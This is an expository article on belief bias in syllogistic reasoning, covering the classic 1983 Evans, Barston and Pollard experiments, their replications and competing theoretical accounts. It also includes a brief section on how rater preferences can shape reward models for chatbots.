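# Belief bias: how the believability of a conclusion affects judgments of the argument for it

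## Validity, believability and the early experiments

Belief bias is the tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject arguments with unbelievable ones, whether or not the arguments are valid. Psychologists have studied it since at least the 1920s, and it is one of the most researched errors in human reasoning. Most of the classic evidence comes from laboratory tasks in which people, usually students, read a short argument and decide whether its conclusion follows.

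An argument is a group of statements, one of which (the conclusion) is meant to follow from the others (the premises). It is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. As Pollard (1979) points out in *Human Reasoning*, a valid argument can consist entirely of false statements, and an invalid one entirely of true statements.

Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, show how a believable conclusion can make an invalid argument seem valid. Their example is: all flowers have petals; all roses have petals; therefore all roses are flowers. Many people call this valid, and the conclusion is true. But the premises establish only that flowers and roses both have petals, which is not enough to show that roses are flowers. Replacing "flowers" with "poppies" gives an argument of the same form with true premises and a false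 conclusion: all poppies have petals; all roses have petals; therefore all roses are poppies.

A valid argument can also have an absurd conclusion. A 1938 test of mental abilities, which Parrott (1967) describes in *The Effects of Premise Content on Accuracy and Solution Time*, included the premises "all haystacks are catfish" and "all catfish are typewriters". It follows that all haystacks are typewriters. This argument is not sound, because a sound argument is a valid one with true premises, and its conclusion is therefore also true. People deciding what to believe usually care about soundness, but experimenters in this field ask only about validity and tell their subjects to assume the premises are true.

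### Four kinds of statement

Most of the arguments in these experiments are syllogisms. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion that relate three categories, and each of its statements takes one of four forms.

| Form | Example | Does the reversed statement follow? |
|---|---|---|
| All A are B | All cats are animals | No |
| No A are B | No cats are dogs | Yes |
| Some A are B | Some cats are good pets | Yes |
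| Some A are not B | Some animals are not cats | No |

"Some" here means "at least some", so "some cats are good pets" is true even if every cat is a good pet. In conversation the word often implies "not all", which confused early subjects enough that later experimenters began explaining it in their instructions.

A conclusion is possible if it is true in at least one situation that fits the premises, and necessary if it is true in all of them. An argument is valid only if its conclusion is necessary. The two premises about petals fit a world in which all roses are flowers, but they also fit a world in which only some roses are, or none. "All roses are flowers" is therefore possible but not necessary, and the argument is invalid. A person who stops after finding one situation in which the premises and conclusion are all true will mistakenly call it valid.

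### Crossing validity with believability

To separate the effects of logic and belief, an experimenter has to vary an argument's validity and its conclusion's believability independently. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) made a two-by-two design the standard way to do this with *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. One set of their problems follows, with "cheap" replacing "inexpensive".

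| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | **Conflict.** No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| **Invalid** | **Conflict.** No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |

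The table uses only two pairs of premises, and each pair supports one of the two conclusions but not the other. If no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, then those cigarettes are not addictive, so the top-right argument is valid. The same premises allow every addictive thing to be a cigarette, so the bottom-left argument is invalid, even though its conclusion is believable.

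The two cells marked "conflict" hold the conflict problems, on which logic and belief point to different answers. In the other two cells, a person can reach the right answer without using logic. Researchers compare the cells by their endorsement rates, the share of responses in which people judge a given kind of argument valid. These rates would be the same in both columns for someone who followed only logic, and the same in both rows for someone who followed only belief.

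### Experiments before 1980

Gustav Störring, a philosopher and psychologist then in Zurich, published the first experiments on deduction in 1908, as Pfeifer and Schmid (2025) recount in *Störring and Lindworsky*. Few people noticed them, and histories of the subject tend to start with an American monograph that Wilkins published in 1928. Wilkins gave students a four-part test that repeated the same logical forms in each part. One part used everyday words, another used letters, and a third used obscure or invented words such as "tiksatopses". The fourth used what she called suggestive material, mostly arguments that were invalid but had true conclusions, or valid but had false ones. Students generally did best with the everyday words.

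The suggestive items were harder, which looks like belief bias, but Parrott found reasons for caution. Wilkins alone had decided which items would strike undergraduates as suggestive, the parts of her test did not match exactly in logical structure, and she did little statistical testing of the differences between them.

Better evidence came from Janis and Frick (1943), in *The relationship between attitudes toward conclusions and errors in judging logical validity*. They asked graduate students whether they agreed with each conclusion and whether the argument was valid. The students made more errors when belief and validity conflicted. Among conclusions they accepted, they made more errors on invalid arguments than on valid ones, and among conclusions they rejected, they made more errors on valid arguments. Wallace (1970), whose Glasgow thesis *Reasoning Ability in Subjects of High Intelligence*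 reviewed this literature item by item, thought this was one of the few studies to survive scrutiny. Evans and colleagues were more critical of the early work as a whole. Among other things, they objected that some experimenters collected believability ratings and validity judgments in the same session, where either answer could influence the other. Wallace believed that Janis and Frick had kept that risk low.

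Other studies in the 1940s examined how emotion distorts reasoning in wartime. Morgan and Morton reported in 1944 that people's choices among possible conclusions shifted when the arguments concerned emotionally charged subjects instead of letters. They attributed the shift to personal convictions, which they had not measured. Their charged arguments were also much wordier than the lettered ones and contained terms like "most", "usually" and "may be", which encourage readers to estimate how likely a conclusion is. Any of these differences could have changed people's answers.

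Lefford's 1946 study has a subtler fault, which is that ordinary belief bias could have produced most of the effect he attributed to emotion. His subjects judged twenty emotional syllogisms and twenty neutral ones. About 74 percent of them scored under 10 points out of 100 on the emotional half, while fewer than 10 percent did that badly on the neutral half. Wallace later reviewed the items and tried to guess what American students of 1941 would have believed. He found that the truth of the conclusion agreed with the validity of the argument in thirteen neutral items and clashed with it in none, compared with four agreements and eleven clashes among the emotional items. Two American women who did not know the purpose of the exercise repeated it, and their judgments leaned the same way. These are guesses about other people's beliefs decades earlier, so the exact counts deserve little weight,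 but the imbalance is large.

In 1962 the psychologist Mary Henle, by contrast, thought that many apparent failures of logic came from people who had not accepted the logical task. In one of her problems, a Mrs Shivers argues that it is important to talk about household problems because they are on our minds and it is important to talk about what is on our minds. Some of Henle's subjects disputed a premise when they were asked whether the conclusion follows. Wallace replied that the problem is worded so informally that it practically reads as a question about whether Mrs Shivers has made her case, which is a question about soundness. He seems right, which means that an experimenter who words the task loosely can record belief bias in people who are competently answering a question she did not intend.

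### Reversed premises

Revlin, Leirer and colleagues (1980) made a more systematic challenge in *The belief-bias effect in formal reasoning*. They argued that people reason logically enough, but from premises they have misread. Typically, people take "all A are B" to mean that all B are A as well. Wilkins had already seen this error in about 26 percent of her students, who thought that if all good students get high marks in intelligence tests, then everyone with high marks must be a good student.

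People who reverse a premise can appear to show belief bias. Older studies used syllogisms like this one: all Russians are Bolsheviks; some Bolsheviks are undemocratic; so some undemocratic people are Russian. The argument is invalid, since the undemocratic Bolsheviks might all come from elsewhere. A student who accepts it appears to be influenced by a prejudice about Russians. But the student may have taken the first premise to mean that all Bolsheviks are Russians too, in which case the conclusion follows, because the undemocratic Bolsheviks must be Russians.

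In this account, which Revlin and colleagues call the conversion model, knowledge still affects the answer, but through how people interpret the premises. People who hear that all horses are animals don't conclude that all animals are horses, because they know that there are other animals. They have no such knowledge to stop them from reversing a premise about letters, or about categories that might well coincide. Changing the topic may therefore change how people read the premises as well as how believable they find the conclusion, and the older studies had not separated the two effects.

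To test the model, Revlin and colleagues gave 26 students sixteen syllogisms with controversial premises, such as "all Republicans are upper class people", and neutral conclusions. The students chose among five answers, one of which was that nothing followed. They also filled in a questionnaire that asked, for each pair of categories, what percentage of each belonged to the other. In some of the syllogisms, reversing a premise changes the answer. On these, students who believed the reversed premise gave, 82 percent of the time, the wrong answer that the model predicted, against 49 percent for students who did not believe it. On syllogisms where a reversal makes no difference to the answer, the two groups behaved alike. Believing the premise as stated had no effect either.

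This is decent evidence that people reverse premises and that their beliefs influence when they do it, but weaker evidence that reversal explains everything. Students who said they did not hold the belief meant to cause the predicted error still made it at a rate of 49 percent, whereas blind guessing among five answers would produce it only about 20 percent of the time.

A second experiment tested belief in the conclusion directly. Revlin and colleagues gave 25 students forms of syllogism in which reversing a premise should not matter. The students were right 83 percent of the time when logic and belief agreed. When the two conflicted, they were right about 66 percent of the time on both valid and invalid problems. Revlin and colleagues considered the remaining belief bias modest. They noted that the most common mistake on conflict problems was answering that nothing followed, rather than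 picking the believable conclusion.

Evans and colleagues thought the experiment had understated the effect, partly because the logical answer could be believable too. In one problem, the premises were that a Harem Club has some Arabian sheiks in it but no U.S. governors. The logical answer is "some Arabian sheiks are not U.S. governors", and Revlin and colleagues counted choosing it as following logic over belief, because the believable answer was supposed to be that no sheiks are governors. But the logical answer is also obviously true, so a student could choose it without overriding any belief. Evans and colleagues also objected that most of the problems were valid, although earlier work suggested that belief has more influence on invalid ones. In addition, the correct answer to the valid problems was worded like the premises, which attracts people who are not reasoning much. To address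 these objections, they showed one conclusion at a time and used only premises that can safely be reversed, and they found a large belief bias.

### Believing and wanting

Belief bias differs from motivated reasoning, in which people reach a conclusion because they want it to be true. Trippas and colleagues distinguish the two by what is at stake for the reasoner. Belief sways judgments even when hardly anyone cares about the conclusion, such as whether roses are flowers or whether some addictive things are not cigarettes. An explanation of belief bias therefore cannot depend on a wish to protect one's side, faith or self-image.

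Beliefs that people care about also affect how they judge syllogisms. In the four studies of *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023), participants' politics influenced their judgments of syllogisms with political content but not of syllogisms without it, and a commitment to environmentalism had similar effects. Paying people for correct answers did not weaken the influence. Partisans differ in what they think is true as well as in what they would like to be true, so the belief bias seen with syllogisms about roses and cigarettes would predict much the same pattern as motivated reasoning. These two explanations are also hard to separate in Lefford's results with emotional syllogisms.

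### Raters and reward models

Companies now also use judgments of arguments to build AI systems. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then refine its behaviour with the help of raters, who are people or other models whose judgments serve to train or evaluate the system. Commonly, a rater sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Nobody can rate every answer a system might give, so developers use many thousands of these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that scores an answer by predicting how raters would judge it. They then adjust the chatbot, over many rounds, toward answers that score highly. The reward model learns from the raters' choices, whatever the reasons for them. If raters regularly prefer a weak argument for a believable conclusion to a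 strong argument for an unbelievable one, the scores will tend to reflect that preference, and further training will push the chatbot toward it.

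## The 1983 experiments of Evans, Barston and Pollard

Evans, Barston and Pollard ran three experiments with a total of 120 students at what was then Plymouth Polytechnic in England. Unlike a rater choosing the better of two answers, who may reasonably consider whether their conclusions are true, the students were told to judge only whether the conclusion followed. Belief still had a large effect on their answers. Many later researchers have reused the design, and some have reused the syllogisms.

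### Choosing the syllogisms

Every problem in Experiment 1 had one premise of the form "no A are B" and one of the form "some C are B". The valid conclusion was "some C are not A", and the invalid one was "some A are not C". Evans and colleagues could make either conclusion believable or unbelievable by choosing which category was A and which was C. For example, most people accept that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but few believe that some cigarettes are not addictive.

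They chose these forms partly to test the conversion model of Revlin and colleagues. Both premises can be reversed without changing their meaning, so a student who reverses them should still reach the right answer. If reversing premises caused belief bias, these problems should not produce it.

The forms also control for the atmosphere effect. Woodworth and Sells proposed in 1935 that people favour conclusions that sound like the premises, whatever the logic. A premise with "no" and a premise with "some" suggest a conclusion with "some ... are not". All four kinds of problem had conclusions worded that way, so atmosphere could have made students more willing to accept conclusions in general, but it could not have made them prefer one kind to another.

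To check that the conclusions were as believable or unbelievable as they seemed, Evans and colleagues had 32 other people rate them from 1 to 7.

The 24 participants in Experiment 1 were paid undergraduates with no experience of such tasks. They read the two premises of each syllogism among other sentences in a passage of about 80 words, written like a short article on current affairs. One passage discussed the uses of dogs and public worry about their temperament, and included the premises that no highly trained dogs are vicious and that some police dogs are vicious. The students had to judge whether, if the passage was true, it followed that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. It doesn't follow, because every highly trained dog might be a police dog. The other topics were smoking, wealth and hard work, and aid to poor countries.

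Each student solved four problems, one of each kind and each on a different topic. The instructions were to answer "yes" if the conclusion necessarily followed and "no" otherwise, and to take as much time as needed. After giving each answer, the student explained it aloud on tape.

The table gives the percentage of students who accepted each kind of conclusion in this experiment and the two that followed. It shows the cigarette version of each problem, but the percentages cover all the topics. The averages are weighted by the number of students.

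| Problem | Exp. 1 (24 students) | Exp. 2 (64) | Exp. 3 (32) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid, believable.** No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92 | 86 | 91 | 89 |
| **Valid, unbelievable.** No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46 | 62 | 53 | 56 |
| **Invalid, believable.** No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92 | 66 | 67 | 71 |
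| **Invalid, unbelievable.** No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8 | 13 | 6 | 10 |

In Experiment 1, when the conclusion was believable, 22 of the 24 students accepted the valid one and 22 accepted the invalid one. Validity mattered only when the conclusion was unbelievable. In that case, 11 students accepted the valid conclusion and 2 accepted the invalid one.

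Students were right 92 percent of the time when logic and belief agreed and 27 percent when they conflicted. Revlin and colleagues had called belief bias modest after finding a much smaller drop.

### Changing the task

Experiment 2 tested whether the procedure had produced these results. The passages might have distracted students from the premises, and having to justify each answer might have changed the answers. Evans and colleagues divided 64 students into four groups of 16. One group followed the procedure of Experiment 1, and another saw the premises and conclusion without a passage. A third thought aloud while working on the problems, and the last did not have to explain anything.

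Belief bias appeared in all four groups. Statistical tests found no reliable differences between them, but groups of 16 are too small to rule out moderate ones. Students who saw only the premises accepted 44 percent of the invalid but believable conclusions, while the other groups accepted between 63 and 75 percent, a difference of three to five people. The passages may have added a little to the bias without being its main cause.

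Experiment 2 also tested whether students had accepted more valid conclusions because of the order of the categories rather than logic. Johnson-Laird and Steedman had shown that people prefer conclusions that mention the categories in a particular order, which depends on how the premises are arranged. In Experiment 1 the valid conclusions always ran from C to A and the invalid ones from A to C, so a student who merely preferred the C-to-A order would have seemed to be reasoning logically. In Experiment 2 half the students saw only C-to-A conclusions and half saw only A-to-C conclusions, for both valid and invalid problems. The order had no significant effect, and students still accepted more valid conclusions than invalid ones.

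Students could also have appeared to reason logically by merely matching the wording of the premise and conclusion. In the valid problems, "some" went with the same category in both, as in "some cigarettes are cheap, so some cigarettes are not addictive." In the invalid problems, it went with a different category in the conclusion. Matching would therefore have led students to accept more valid arguments than invalid ones.

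For Experiment 3, Evans and colleagues added problems that arranged the terms differently, as "no B are A" and "some B are C". In these problems "some" goes with B, which does not appear in the conclusion, so matching cannot help. The 32 first-year psychology students solved four problems in each arrangement. In both arrangements, they accepted 91 percent of valid believable conclusions and 53 percent of valid unbelievable ones, and their acceptance rates for invalid problems were also close between arrangements. This similarity is good evidence that the effect of validity came from some sensitivity to logic.

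Experiment 3 also had stricter instructions, in case students had not understood that they were supposed to judge logic alone. They were to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically from the information given, and they heard this condition again at the end. The students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid but believable conclusions. On conflict problems they were right 43 percent of the time. When logic and belief agreed, the percentages in the table imply that they were right about 93 percent of the time. (The text of the paper gives 97 percent, which seems to be a slip.)

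### The logic-by-belief interaction

Belief and validity both affected the answers, and validity had a larger effect when the conclusion was unbelievable. On the averages in the table, students accepted 56 percent of valid arguments and 10 percent of invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, a gap of 46 points. When it was believable, they accepted 89 percent of valid arguments and 71 percent of invalid ones, a gap of 18 points.

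Making a conclusion believable raised acceptance by 33 points for valid arguments and by 61 points for invalid ones, the same 28-point difference. This pattern is the logic-by-belief interaction. Kaufman and Goldstein had reported in 1967 that belief matters more for invalid arguments, but Evans and colleagues found the pattern repeatedly and with better controls. The interaction became the main result that theories of belief bias tried to explain.

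The interaction was 38 points in Experiment 1, 29 in Experiment 2 and 23 in Experiment 3. The last result fell just short of statistical significance (p = .067). If there were really no interaction, chance would produce one at least this large in about 7 experiments out of 100, and the usual limit is 5. Evans and colleagues thought the stricter instructions might have weakened the interaction. That is possible, but the experiment had only 32 students, and the estimate is close enough to the one from Experiment 2 that the difference could easily be noise.

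One explanation they considered was that people check an argument more carefully when they disbelieve its conclusion. The interaction looks like better reasoning about unbelievable conclusions, but that interpretation depends on assumptions about measurement that later researchers disputed.

### What the students said

The recordings give some idea of what students attended to. Evans and colleagues noted whether each explanation mentioned both relevant premises, and whether it included anything irrelevant, from elsewhere in the passage or from outside it.

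The clearest contrast came from the valid but unbelievable problem in Experiment 2. Of the 48 students who had to speak, 29 accepted the conclusion, and 24 of those 29 mentioned both premises. Only one of the 19 who rejected it mentioned both. Fourteen of the 19 made irrelevant remarks, compared with four of the 29. The contrast was weaker in Experiment 3, where the difference in mentioning the premises was not significant and irrelevant remarks showed no clear pattern.

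Six students in Experiment 2 accepted an argument that was both invalid and unbelievable. All six mentioned both premises and nothing irrelevant. Evans and colleagues sensibly concluded that these students had ignored belief and tried to reason from the premises, but made a mistake.

In Experiments 2 and 3, 48 students thought aloud while working. In about 40 percent of cases they mentioned only the conclusion. In somewhat more than a quarter they started with the conclusion and then turned to at least one premise, and in about another quarter they started with a premise and then turned to the conclusion. The table shows how often their answers to the conflict problems followed belief instead of logic.

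| What the student mentioned | Valid, unbelievable (%) | Invalid, believable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conclusion | 70 | 73 |
| The conclusion, then a premise | 48 | 78 |
| A premise, then the conclusion | 30 | 54 |

Students who went from the premises to the conclusion showed the least bias on both valid and invalid problems. Those who mentioned only the conclusion showed the most overall, although on invalid problems the students who went from the conclusion back to the premises showed slightly more. Each percentage comes from roughly 20 to 40 answers, so this small difference may be due to chance. Starting from the premises reduced belief bias but didn't remove it, since students who did so still accepted over half of the invalid but believable conclusions.

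It is harder to know whether these remarks describe how the students reached their answers. Wason and Evans had argued in 1975, from work on a different reasoning task, that people often invent logical-sounding justifications for answers they reached in some other way. Some of the 1983 recordings suggest the same. Students who mentioned only the conclusion rejected 98 percent of unbelievable conclusions when the argument was invalid but 70 percent when it was valid, so the premises must have influenced them somewhat.

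Across the three experiments, students made irrelevant remarks in 60 percent of cases when they accepted an invalid but believable conclusion, and in 43 percent when they rejected it. Evans and colleagues took this as a sign that the students who accepted it noticed some conflict with logic and were looking for other reasons to justify their answer. They thought the recordings reflected partly real reasoning and partly rationalisation.

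In Experiment 3, each student judged two valid problems with unbelievable conclusions, each with a different arrangement of terms. Of the 16 students who accepted the conclusion in one arrangement, nine also accepted the conclusion in the other, as did eight of the 16 who had rejected the first. A student's answer to one problem therefore barely helped to predict the answer to the other. Evans and colleagues inferred that logic and belief compete within each person, rather than that some students reason and others go by belief. The result supports this inference, but a single pair of problems per student, on different topics, would reveal a stable difference between people only if it was large.

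### Showing the conclusion first

The recordings cannot establish that looking at the conclusion causes belief bias, because students might have talked about the conclusion after they had already made up their minds on the basis of belief. If looking at the conclusion does cause the bias, making people look at it first should increase the bias.

In *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task*, Lambell, Evans and Handley (1999) tested the idea on 80 Plymouth undergraduates, using the 1983 materials without passages. Each student judged eight syllogisms on a computer. Half the students saw the conclusion above the premises, and half saw the usual order. Within each half, some saw the whole syllogism at once, while others had to wait three seconds between the first part and the rest.

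The experiment was also a replication. Across all students, the acceptance rates were 74 percent for valid, believable conclusions, 59 percent for valid, unbelievable ones, 70 percent for invalid, believable ones and 29 percent for invalid, unbelievable ones. Students accepted more invalid, unbelievable conclusions than in 1983, and believability had a smaller overall effect, at 28 points compared with 47. Validity made a difference of 4 points for believable conclusions and 30 for unbelievable ones, so the interaction was almost the same size as in 1983.

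Putting the conclusion first did not increase belief bias. Students who saw the conclusion first accepted 61 percent of believable conclusions and 36 percent of unbelievable ones, a gap of 25 points. Students who saw the premises first accepted 83 percent and 52 percent, a gap of 31 points. The difference between the gaps was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

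The order of presentation did change the effect of logic. With the premises first, students accepted 79 percent of valid arguments and 56 percent of invalid ones. With the conclusion first, they accepted 54 and 43 percent, a difference that was not significant. They also accepted fewer arguments overall and took longer to answer, averaging 19.4 seconds compared with 15.6. The three-second delay had no effect on belief bias or logical performance.

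Lambell and colleagues suggested that people naturally reason from premises to conclusion, and that starting with the conclusion interferes with this. To explain why belief bias had not increased, they proposed that it might already have been as strong as it could get. This is hard to accept, because the bias had been much larger in 1983. A simpler possibility is that the manipulation was too weak, since students who saw everything at once could read it in any order. Either way, the experiment provides little direct support for the idea that attending to the conclusion first makes people biased.

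### Limits and later replications

The 1983 samples were small and came from one institution. Each student judged only one problem of each kind in the first two experiments and two in the third, so the percentages are a reasonable guide to the group but a poor one to any individual. The materials were also narrow, covering four topics in the first two experiments and eight in the third.

The unbelievable conclusions were also only mildly unbelievable. People had rated the believable ones close to the top of the seven-point scale, but the unbelievable ones averaged about a point below the midpoint, and one averaged 3.8, which is nearly neutral. Belief may therefore have raised acceptance of the believable conclusions more than it lowered acceptance of the unbelievable ones. As Evans and colleagues recognised, such an imbalance could produce some of the interaction without any difference in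 how people reasoned.

Experiments of this kind have another difficulty, because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. Someone who rejects the argument that some cigarettes are not addictive may be reacting to the premise that no addictive things are cheap, but the experiment would record this as a reaction to the conclusion. When a reviewer of the paper raised this point, Evans and colleagues replied that most students had focused on the conclusion, and that 70 percent of those who worked from the premises accepted the valid but unbelievable argument. Odd premises are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the bias, though they may have had some effect.

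The experiments also had no neutral conclusions to serve as a baseline, so it is impossible to say whether students were accepting too many believable conclusions or rejecting too many unbelievable ones. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, 1992) and *Debiasing by instruction* (Evans, Newstead and colleagues, 1994) later included neutral conclusions. According to Lambell and colleagues, who summarise both studies, only the unbelievable conclusions differed significantly from the neutral ones. This suggests that belief bias is mainly a tendency to reject conclusions people don't believe. It also fits poorly with the worry that disbelief had been the weaker influence in 1983.

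Instructions have had mixed effects on belief bias. In one experiment, Newstead and colleagues found that the bias did not persist when they explained logical necessity more fully. *Debiasing by instruction* reports an exact replication of that condition, but this time belief had a significant effect. Different elaborated instructions, which did not refer specifically to necessity, reduced the bias. The paper concludes that instructions can weaken belief bias but not eliminate it.

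Robison and Unsworth (2017), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found the basic effect in larger samples, of 157 and 122 people. The interaction between validity and believability is less general. Newstead and colleagues found that it disappeared when the premises ruled out every invalid conclusion. In the 1983 problems, the invalid conclusions were always consistent with the premises, which made it more excusable for students to accept them.

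Belief bias is also less reliable when people produce a conclusion themselves. Barston's doctoral thesis, *An investigation into belief biases in reasoning* (1986), reports no belief bias in two experiments of this kind with similar content. *Belief bias and figural bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Morley, Evans and Handley, 2004) likewise reports the bias when people evaluated conclusions but not when they produced them. Oakhill and Johnson-Laird had found an effect on produced conclusions in 1985, and Barston suspected that such tasks need stronger beliefs to show it. The mild beliefs in the 1983 materials were enough to sway people judging a conclusion they were given.

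## Where belief enters the reasoning

Psychologists have proposed several accounts of the logic-by-belief interaction, which differ over what people do first and what makes them think further.

The differences are easiest to see in the invalid but believable argument about cigarettes: no addictive things are cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion doesn't follow, because every addictive thing might be an expensive cigarette.

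### Selective scrutiny

One explanation that Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) considered is that people look at the conclusion first and accept it if they believe it. If they find it unbelievable, they check whether it follows from the premises. Someone who approaches the cigarette problem this way agrees that some addictive things are not cigarettes and answers "yes" without using the premises.

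If everyone did this, people would accept believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed, and validity would matter only for unbelievable ones. The first 1983 experiment fits this prediction exactly, but in the other two, students accepted valid believable conclusions 20 and 24 percentage points more often than invalid ones. Trippas (2013), in *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias*, cites similar results from later experiments as evidence against selective scrutiny. A defender could reply that people sometimes check believable conclusions, but less often than unbelievable ones. This weaker version still implies that people put more work into unbelievable conclusions, which researchers later tested by timing how long people took to respond.

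Another test is to make the problems harder. If people consult their beliefs first and reason only afterwards, harder problems should lead to more logical mistakes without making people rely more on belief. Evans and Pollard reported this pattern in 1990. Klauer, Musch and Naumer later objected that answers to the harder problems varied less overall, so a belief effect of the same size was relatively more important.

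Stupple and Ball (2008), in *Belief–logic conflict resolution in syllogistic reasoning*, ran another test with 48 students at the University of Derby. Each student judged sixteen syllogisms whose conclusions were true or false by definition, such as "some animals are not cats" and "some cats are not animals". In half of the syllogisms, the category shared by the premises came at the end of the first premise and the start of the second. In the other half, it came at the start of the first and the end of the second. People find this second arrangement harder because they have to reorder the terms in their heads. The table shows the percentage of conclusions that students accepted.

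| Problem | Easier arrangement | Harder arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 76 | 88 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 72 | 60 |
| Invalid, believable | 71 | 61 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 36 | 25 |

Believability raised acceptance by about 20 points in the easier arrangement and 32 in the harder one. Selective scrutiny does not predict the larger effect in the harder arrangement. One weakness of the experiment is that the harder arrangement did not make students worse at logic. The gap in acceptance between valid and invalid arguments was about 10 points larger there, although the difference was not significant. Students looked at the conclusions for longer in the harder arrangement, so it probably was more demanding, but Stupple and Ball advised some caution about the acceptance rates.

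### Misinterpreted necessity

The 1983 paper also offered an explanation in which people begin with the premises. They accept a conclusion that must be true and reject one that cannot be. If the conclusion is possible but not necessary, they don't fully understand that this makes the argument invalid, so they are unsure what to answer and go by whether they believe the conclusion.

In the cigarette problem, such a person works out that the premises neither prove nor rule out the conclusion. Some addictive things are plainly not cigarettes, so the person answers "yes". If the premises left an unbelievable conclusion equally open, the person would answer "no". If people reason this way, they should accept nearly all valid conclusions, whatever they believe, and their beliefs should affect only their answers to invalid arguments.

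Newstead and colleagues tested misinterpreted necessity against selective scrutiny in the first two of their five experiments, where the interaction disappeared. The premises of every problem either established the conclusion or ruled it out. For example, the premises "all roses are plants" and "all plants are living things" rule out the conclusion "some roses are not living things". No conclusion was possible but unproven, so misinterpreted necessity predicts no interaction. Selective scrutiny still predicts one, because people would accept believable conclusions without checking them.

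Other evidence is less favourable. If the interaction arises because people misunderstand necessity, a good explanation of necessity should remove it. Barston gave people extended instruction on how to interpret the task logically, but the interaction remained. She concluded that selective scrutiny fitted her results better. Trippas describes a 1994 study in which Gilinsky and Judd found the interaction even on simple problems where no conclusion could be possible without being necessary.

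The account fails most clearly on valid arguments. Students in 1983 accepted these much less often when they disbelieved the conclusion, and the same happened in Stupple and Ball's harder arrangement. People who turn to belief only when a conclusion is possible but unproven should accept valid arguments equally often whether or not they believe the conclusion.

Quayle and Ball revised the account to deal with some of these problems. In their version, called metacognitive uncertainty, people fall back on belief because the problem has overloaded their working memory, the limited store for information in use. Invalid arguments overload it more often. From the premises about cigarettes, it follows that some cigarettes are not addictive. The cheap cigarettes make this true, whatever else a person imagines about cigarettes or addictive things. But a person can see that "some addictive things are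 not cigarettes" does not follow only by imagining a second situation, in which every addictive thing is an expensive cigarette, and comparing it with the first.

In *Subjective confidence and the belief bias effect in syllogistic reasoning*, Quayle and Ball (1997) reported that people were more confident in their answers to valid problems than to invalid ones, whether or not the conclusions were believable. They later found that people with enough working memory for the task showed no interaction. The revised account also allows for a general preference for believable conclusions, so an effect of belief on valid arguments no longer contradicts it. But that preference is an extra assumption, and uncertainty about invalid arguments does not explain it.

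### Mental models

In mental models theory, people reason by imagining situations, called models, that fit the premises. To explain belief bias, Oakhill, Johnson-Laird and Garnham proposed in 1989 that people begin by building one model. If the conclusion is false in that model, they reject it. If it is true in the model and they believe it, they accept it. If it is true in the model but they find it unbelievable, they search for counterexamples, which are models in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails.

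A person given the cigarette problem might imagine some cheap cigarettes and, separately, some expensive addictive things. The conclusion is true in this model and agrees with what the person already believes, so the person accepts it and stops looking for other models. Given an invalid argument that some cigarettes are not addictive, the same person would keep looking and might think of a situation in which all cigarettes are addictive. If the argument for that conclusion were valid, the person would find no such situation and would accept the conclusion. Acceptance is therefore high for every kind of argument except invalid ones with unbelievable conclusions.

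The mental models account also explains the first two experiments by Newstead and colleagues. When the premises rule a conclusion out, it is false in the first model people build, so they reject it before their beliefs can affect the search for other models. The third experiment therefore compared the mental models account with misinterpreted necessity. Its results strongly supported the mental models account, and two further experiments also supported it. Newstead and colleagues concluded that people who find a believable conclusion true in their first model do not build others.

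But belief also influences answers to problems that allow only one model, where there are no alternatives to search for. In *Can any ostrich fly?*, Cherubini, Garnham and colleagues (1998) explain that, on the 1989 account, beliefs can also change how people interpret the premises and filter the conclusion at the end, besides cutting the search short. The filter accounts for the effect on one-model problems, but only by assuming that people are reluctant to endorse what they disbelieve, which is much of what the theory was supposed to explain. The account also predicts no interaction on one-model problems, but Gilinsky and Judd found a full one.

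Trippas thinks another objection may be the most serious. Experiments by Evans, Handley, Harper and Johnson-Laird in 1999 suggested that people typically build only one model, even when an argument requires several. If so, few people carry out the search that the account relies on.

### Selective processing

Klauer, Musch and Naumer in 2000, and Evans, Handley and Harper independently in 2001, proposed that people try to build only one model. People first judge whether the conclusion is believable. If it is, they look for a situation in which the premises and the conclusion are all true, and if it is unbelievable, they look for one in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

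In the cigarette problem, a person looks for an addictive thing that is neither cheap nor a cigarette, and thinks of cocaine. This example supports the conclusion, so the person answers "yes" without asking whether another situation would refute it. If an invalid argument has an unbelievable conclusion, the person looks for a refutation, finds one and correctly answers "no". A valid argument has no refutation, so a person who looks for one should end up accepting even an unbelievable conclusion.

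This search alone would produce no belief bias on valid arguments. Evans's version of the account therefore adds a default response of accepting believable conclusions and rejecting unbelievable ones. Some people give this response without reasoning further, so they would reject valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions, as many of the 1983 students did.

*Necessity, possibility and belief* (Evans, Handley and Harper, 2001) reports three experiments in which people judged whether conclusions were necessary, or whether they were possible, given the premises. The syllogisms included valid and invalid kinds whose conclusions people often endorse, as well as kinds whose conclusions they rarely endorse. People were markedly more likely to reject unbelievable conclusions than neutral or abstract ones, on every kind of syllogism and whether they were judging necessity or possibility. They were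 also more likely to accept believable conclusions, an effect that earlier experiments with neutral conclusions had not clearly shown.

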